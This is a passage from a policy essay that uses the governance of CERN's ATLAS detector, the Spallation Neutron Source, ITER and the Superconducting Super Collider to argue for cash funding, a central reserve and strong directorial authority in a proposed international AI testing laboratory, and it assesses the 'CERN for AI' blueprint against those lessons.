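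One reason is that the people who built the parts would also use the detector. A physicist who spent ten years on a sensor could publish nothing if the magnet around it failed. By contrast, the firms that make ITER's components get paid whether or not the reactor produces fusion power.

ATLAS also had a common fund from the start. According to CERN (2008), the funding agencies shared the cost of common items in proportion to what they had promised for the rest of the detector, and each institute had to pay at least 100,000 francs in cash. In the agreement Gregorio describes, these items included the magnet and assembly, and CERN placed the contracts. The agencies' representatives monitored the fund at regular meetings with the managers (CERN's *RRB Meetings* sets out their duties).

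Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014), in *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN*, followed how the groups agreed on a design. Groups challenged one another's proposals and had to justify their own choices to people working on other parts, which taught them enough about their neighbours' work to coordinate later. The study covers only one detector, so it can't show that the arguments caused the success. But it describes something ITER lacked, where contracts and credits separated the people making adjacent parts.

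The in-kind system also had problems. The funding agencies had to make extra payments to complete ATLAS. The United States finished its $531 million contribution to the LHC on budget and ahead of schedule, according to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008). However, that contribution included the magnets whose supports broke in the tunnel in 2007.

An AI laboratory should therefore accept goods from organisations that will depend on the result. An institute that uses the laboratory's shared tests in its own work has a reason to keep its contribution in good order, unlike a ministry that donates an old supercomputer to fulfil a pledge.

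### Six American laboratories, one project

The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee fires protons at a mercury target to release neutrons. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had expected to build a reactor to produce neutrons, but the government cancelled that project in 1995. Oak Ridge knew a lot about reactors but little about accelerators, so other national laboratories had to supply most of the accelerator.

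*Project Management in Large Collaborations*, a 2006 paper by Strawbridge of Oak Ridge, describes how the project worked. The early plan, called "plug-and-play", was for each partner to deliver its part and lend people to assemble and test it. That is close to how ITER was supposed to work. Managers soon dropped the plan because it ignored the problems bound to appear where parts met. The partners' combined installation budgets were also unaffordable, and the experts would have gone home without teaching the Oak Ridge staff to run the machine. Oak Ridge took charge of installation instead. The visiting experts first led the work, then mentored the local staff, and finally just gave advice.

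The central managers had unusual power over their partners. They could help choose who ran the project at each laboratory and contribute to those people's yearly appraisals. All the money passed through the central project. The Department of Energy pays a fee to the organisations that manage its laboratories, and part of that fee depended on how well those organisations did their work on the project.

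The central managers also kept the contingency, as a single reserve for problems nobody had foreseen. Each partner had hidden some spare money in its own estimate, so the managers looked for these hidden reserves and set tight budgets. Strawbridge reports "considerable dialog" with the partners about this, which probably means they disliked it.

Although central control was strong, the partners placed their own contracts because they understood the equipment best. Oak Ridge had only 24 to 48 hours to object to a large contract, after which the partner could go ahead. A joint AI laboratory could use the same rule for its tests, which would go ahead unless a member objected within two days.

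The machine produced its first neutrons in April 2006, and the project finished on time under a revised schedule, at a cost of $1.4 billion. An earlier plan had aimed for the end of 2005 at about $1.36 billion. The department brought in a new director in 1999 after reviewers criticised the project's leadership. The facility did not run steadily at its full design power until 2018.

The bigger problem with using it as a model is that one government owned all six laboratories and could cut a laboratory's fee for poor work. No one can impose that penalty on Japan for delivering an ITER component late.

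### The warnings Oak Ridge gave ITER

Strawbridge wrote the paper before ITER's members signed their treaty, and most of its advice was for them. The table compares the paper's main warnings with what happened later.

| Warning | What happened at ITER |
|---|---|
| Appoint experienced project leaders as soon as possible | The first director was a diplomat, and for almost a decade only Japan could nominate candidates |
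| Review the whole design, and adjust the shares to reduce risk, before the treaty is final | The members signed in 2006 and held a full design review afterwards |
| Agree on a realistic schedule that every member can afford | Staff distrusted the official schedule, and ITER has replaced it twice since |
| Create a central reserve | ITER had none until 2015 |
| In-kind supply encourages members to behave like vendors instead of partners | Domestic agencies resisted changes that would cost them money |
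| Have outside experts review the project regularly | The treaty required management reviews, but the council tried to keep the harshest one quiet |

The members followed only the last piece of advice, and only in part. The warnings about the reserve and about members acting as vendors deserve the most credit, because they were specific and some people at ITER disagreed with them at the time. Advice to hire good leaders is harder to get wrong. Strawbridge was also recommending the methods of Oak Ridge's own project before that project had finished, and the paper contains no warning of problems like the corroded pipes of 2022.

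The paper also suggested ways to pay for a reserve, such as using the contributions of any countries that joined later. When India joined soon afterwards, the smaller members' shares fell from about 10 per cent to 9, and ITER still started without a reserve.

### ITER's repairs after 2015

ITER eventually adopted much of this advice. In 2015 its council approved a plan that gave the new director-general, Bernard Bigot, more authority over technical decisions and created a board where he met the heads of the domestic agencies. It also set up the reserve fund. The central organisation and the agencies formed joint teams for some of the hardest jobs, including the buildings and the vacuum vessel.

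ITER improved quickly at first. Independent reviewers reported in 2016 that the project was performing much better than a year before, and the US Department of Energy recommended that the US stay in it. That year South Korea took over two of Europe's delayed vacuum vessel sectors, which would have been much harder to arrange when the agencies barely cooperated. By the end of 2017, ITER said it had done half of the work needed for its first plasma.

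The improvement did not last. The schedule adopted in 2016 had no time in reserve, and ITER could not keep to it. The defective vacuum vessel sectors reached France even though the vessel had a joint team. In 2022, seven years after the reforms, the project was still completing much less work than planned.

The later recovery came under another director, Pietro Barabaschi, and a slower schedule. So the reforms of 2015 probably helped but were not enough. Their individual effects are impossible to separate, because ITER changed its director, its decision-making and its finances at almost the same time. The reasoning for the reserve fund is the clearest, because the fund removes an agency's main reason for refusing a useful change.

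### Seven choices worth copying

These cases suggest seven choices for an AI laboratory, each with a political price.

| Choice | Failure it addresses | Political price | Form in an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cash | Members refuse useful changes or give unsuitable goods | Money goes abroad | Cash for salaries, security and some computing; goods only where the laboratory could replace them |
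| A central reserve | One surprise delays everything | Parliaments see idle money | A fund for renting chips at short notice |
| A director who can reassign work | One late member holds up the others | Members can lose work they expected | Power to move a late test to another team |
| Work given by competence | Higher prices and weaker results | Some members get little back | Teams compete on a practice model |
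| A design finished before shares are fixed | Members divide up a project that then changes | Governments commit before they know what they will get | A treaty that fixes who decides and leaves the tests open |
| An existing host | Years spent on sites, hiring and legal form | The host gains most | A start inside an institution that already has staff and a payroll |
| A small founding group | Slow negotiations and many vetoes | Excluded countries may distrust the results | Five or six founders, with agreed terms for later members |

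All three projects provide evidence for a central reserve. The Spallation Neutron Source had one and finished on budget, while CERN and ITER got into serious trouble without one. If an AI laboratory held back €20 million of a €100 million budget, it could rent about 30,000 chips for two weeks, at €2 per chip per hour. The reserve would be hard to protect, because a finance ministry looking for savings will notice it. Strict spending rules would help, as would a promise to return whatever is left after a fixed period.

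The case for cash is nearly as good. CERN's experience shows that cash makes recovery easier, but also that governments can cut it. ATLAS shows that a project can accept many in-kind contributions if it has a common fund and contributors who need the whole project to work. A rule against all in-kind contributions would therefore go too far and deprive an AI laboratory of computing time that governments are willing to give.

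During the current upgrade of the LHC, the supplier of some cooling lines fell behind, so CERN invited bids for additional contracts to increase production. CERN's contracts for assembling parts of the new detectors also let it move work to another company if the first has trouble. An AI laboratory could put similar terms in its agreements with members. If a national team missed its deadline for a test, the director could give the test to another team and charge the member whose team was late. Governments would object most when the work was prestigious, so they should agree to these terms before anybody knows who will be late.

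To choose teams by competence, the laboratory would need a fair way to measure it. It could hide 20 flaws in a practice model and count how many each team found. If the best team found 18, a member country's team that found 17 or 18 could share in the real work, as a CERN bidder can win by matching the lowest price. A team that found 11 could train with the others until it improved. The test would be imperfect because real flaws may be stranger than hidden ones, but it would be better evidence of competence than a country's share of the budget.

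The choice about finished designs needs the most adaptation, because an AI laboratory's design will never be finished. CERN's treaty offers a possible solution: it named the accelerators that the first members would build, but required only that the larger one reach energies "above ten gigaelectronvolts". That accelerator's designers had recently learned of a better way to focus particles, which let them build a machine that reached more than twice that energy. A treaty for an AI laboratory could likewise set a minimum, such as enough staff and computing to test several leading models a year, and let the director decide how to meet it.

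The best argument for using an existing host is the failure of the Superconducting Super Collider, an American project planned as a larger rival to the LHC. It had a single government, a cash budget and central management. But the government chose a new site in Texas instead of an existing accelerator laboratory, whereas CERN put the LHC in a tunnel it already had. The American project therefore had to recruit staff and set up an organisation while it was designing the machine. Its estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The new site was only one of several reasons for the failure.

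Hosting the laboratory at Britain's institute, the obvious choice for testing AI, would expose one more project to a change of British policy. The founders could reduce that risk by giving the laboratory its own budget and the right to move. They should also pay local and foreign staff equally, which JET failed to do.

Of the seven choices, a small founding group is the hardest to recommend without reservations. CERN began with twelve countries and EuroHPC with seven, and both grew. CERN's treaty makes latecomers pay towards equipment that earlier members bought, and this money reduces the earlier members' payments. That rewards founders for taking the first risk. But an AI laboratory, unlike CERN, needs access to a few companies' models. Five founders could start work quickly if they included the United States, but without it they might agree on excellent rules and have little to test except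 open-weight models.

### How the CERN for AI blueprint compares

CFG's "CERN for AI" is the most detailed blueprint to test against this list. It does best on central authority. The executive director could appoint and dismiss the other directors, and the board of government representatives would stay out of daily decisions. The heads of research programmes could give grants to whichever partners they thought best. A large team of systems engineers would connect the programmes, a job that ITER neglected. The government representatives' votes would be partly weighted by investment, and the plan includes a procedure for expelling members.

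CFG also handles the unfinished design well. Experts would criticise each new programme for three months before it got full funding, and programmes would normally end after five to seven years. A separate plan would specify how the institution's rules should change if AI became much more dangerous.

The plan's finances are weaker. About €25 billion of the €30–35 billion budget would go to data centres, and CFG suggests that host countries could pay for their own. If they did, much of the largest item would in effect become an in-kind contribution, with the problems that brings. The plan also has no central reserve. An overrun of about a third, like the LHC's, would add more than €8 billion to the cost of the data centres. The overrun should be smaller for standard computers than for a new kind of accelerator, but even 10 per cent would add €2.5 billion.

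CFG says several countries could benefit from hosting research and computing. It rightly warns that governments might favour their own industries, but advertising local benefits will encourage them to ask for more. The plan has no return formula, which leaves the director free to resist these demands but may also lead governments to bargain in private.

The new institution would have no existing host, and it could have 33 founders if all the EU and EEA countries joined along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would not all have to join at once, and CFG would do better to start with the few that are ready to pay.

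Hoos and Irgens, two AI researchers who want a European centre closer to the original CERN, credit CERN's success partly to a treaty, purely public funding and concentration on one site. CFG prefers a faster legal form and wants private partners. Hoos and Irgens have a good point about private money, because a laboratory that depends on AI companies will find it harder to criticise them. Their case for a treaty is weaker, because CERN's treaty didn't prevent the 1996 cut and a treaty for AI could take years, which is too long for this laboratory.

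### Rules or trust?

Three projects are too few to prove that seven rules work, especially when two of the three are well known partly because they succeeded. The Super Collider had several of the same features and failed. Most of the evidence also comes from accelerators, whose builders agree on what a working machine looks like, while members of an AI laboratory may not agree on what counts as a safe model.

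Trust may also explain some of the success credited to the rules. CERN's founders were European countries that wanted to keep their scientists from leaving for America, and their treaty excluded military work. None of them expected to profit from discovering a new particle. Countries in that position can fairly easily accept one vote each and a poor share of the contracts. Seifert attributes much of CERN's founding to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who spent years persuading scientists and governments across Europe. Seifert admits the account is partisan, but Amaldi's work plausibly made a good treaty easier to write.

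Even Strawbridge, whose project had the strictest controls of the three, thought its success depended on the partners' shared wish to succeed. Managers at Oak Ridge spent a lot of time early on getting people from different laboratories used to working together.

Still, trust is only part of the explanation. The national laboratories that worked with Oak Ridge trusted one another enough to cooperate but still hid money in their budgets, and CERN's staff were devoted to their laboratory but still overspent. Rules also matter more when trust is low, as it would be at the start of a laboratory that included both the United States and China. Such a laboratory would also find it hardest to get its members to accept a strong director.

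Founders can build some trust before they need it. The national institutes already run tests together, and a few of them could also put a small amount of cash, say €5 million, into a shared fund and let one manager spend it for a year. If they quarrelled over it, they would learn, with little money at stake, that they were not ready to share €500 million.
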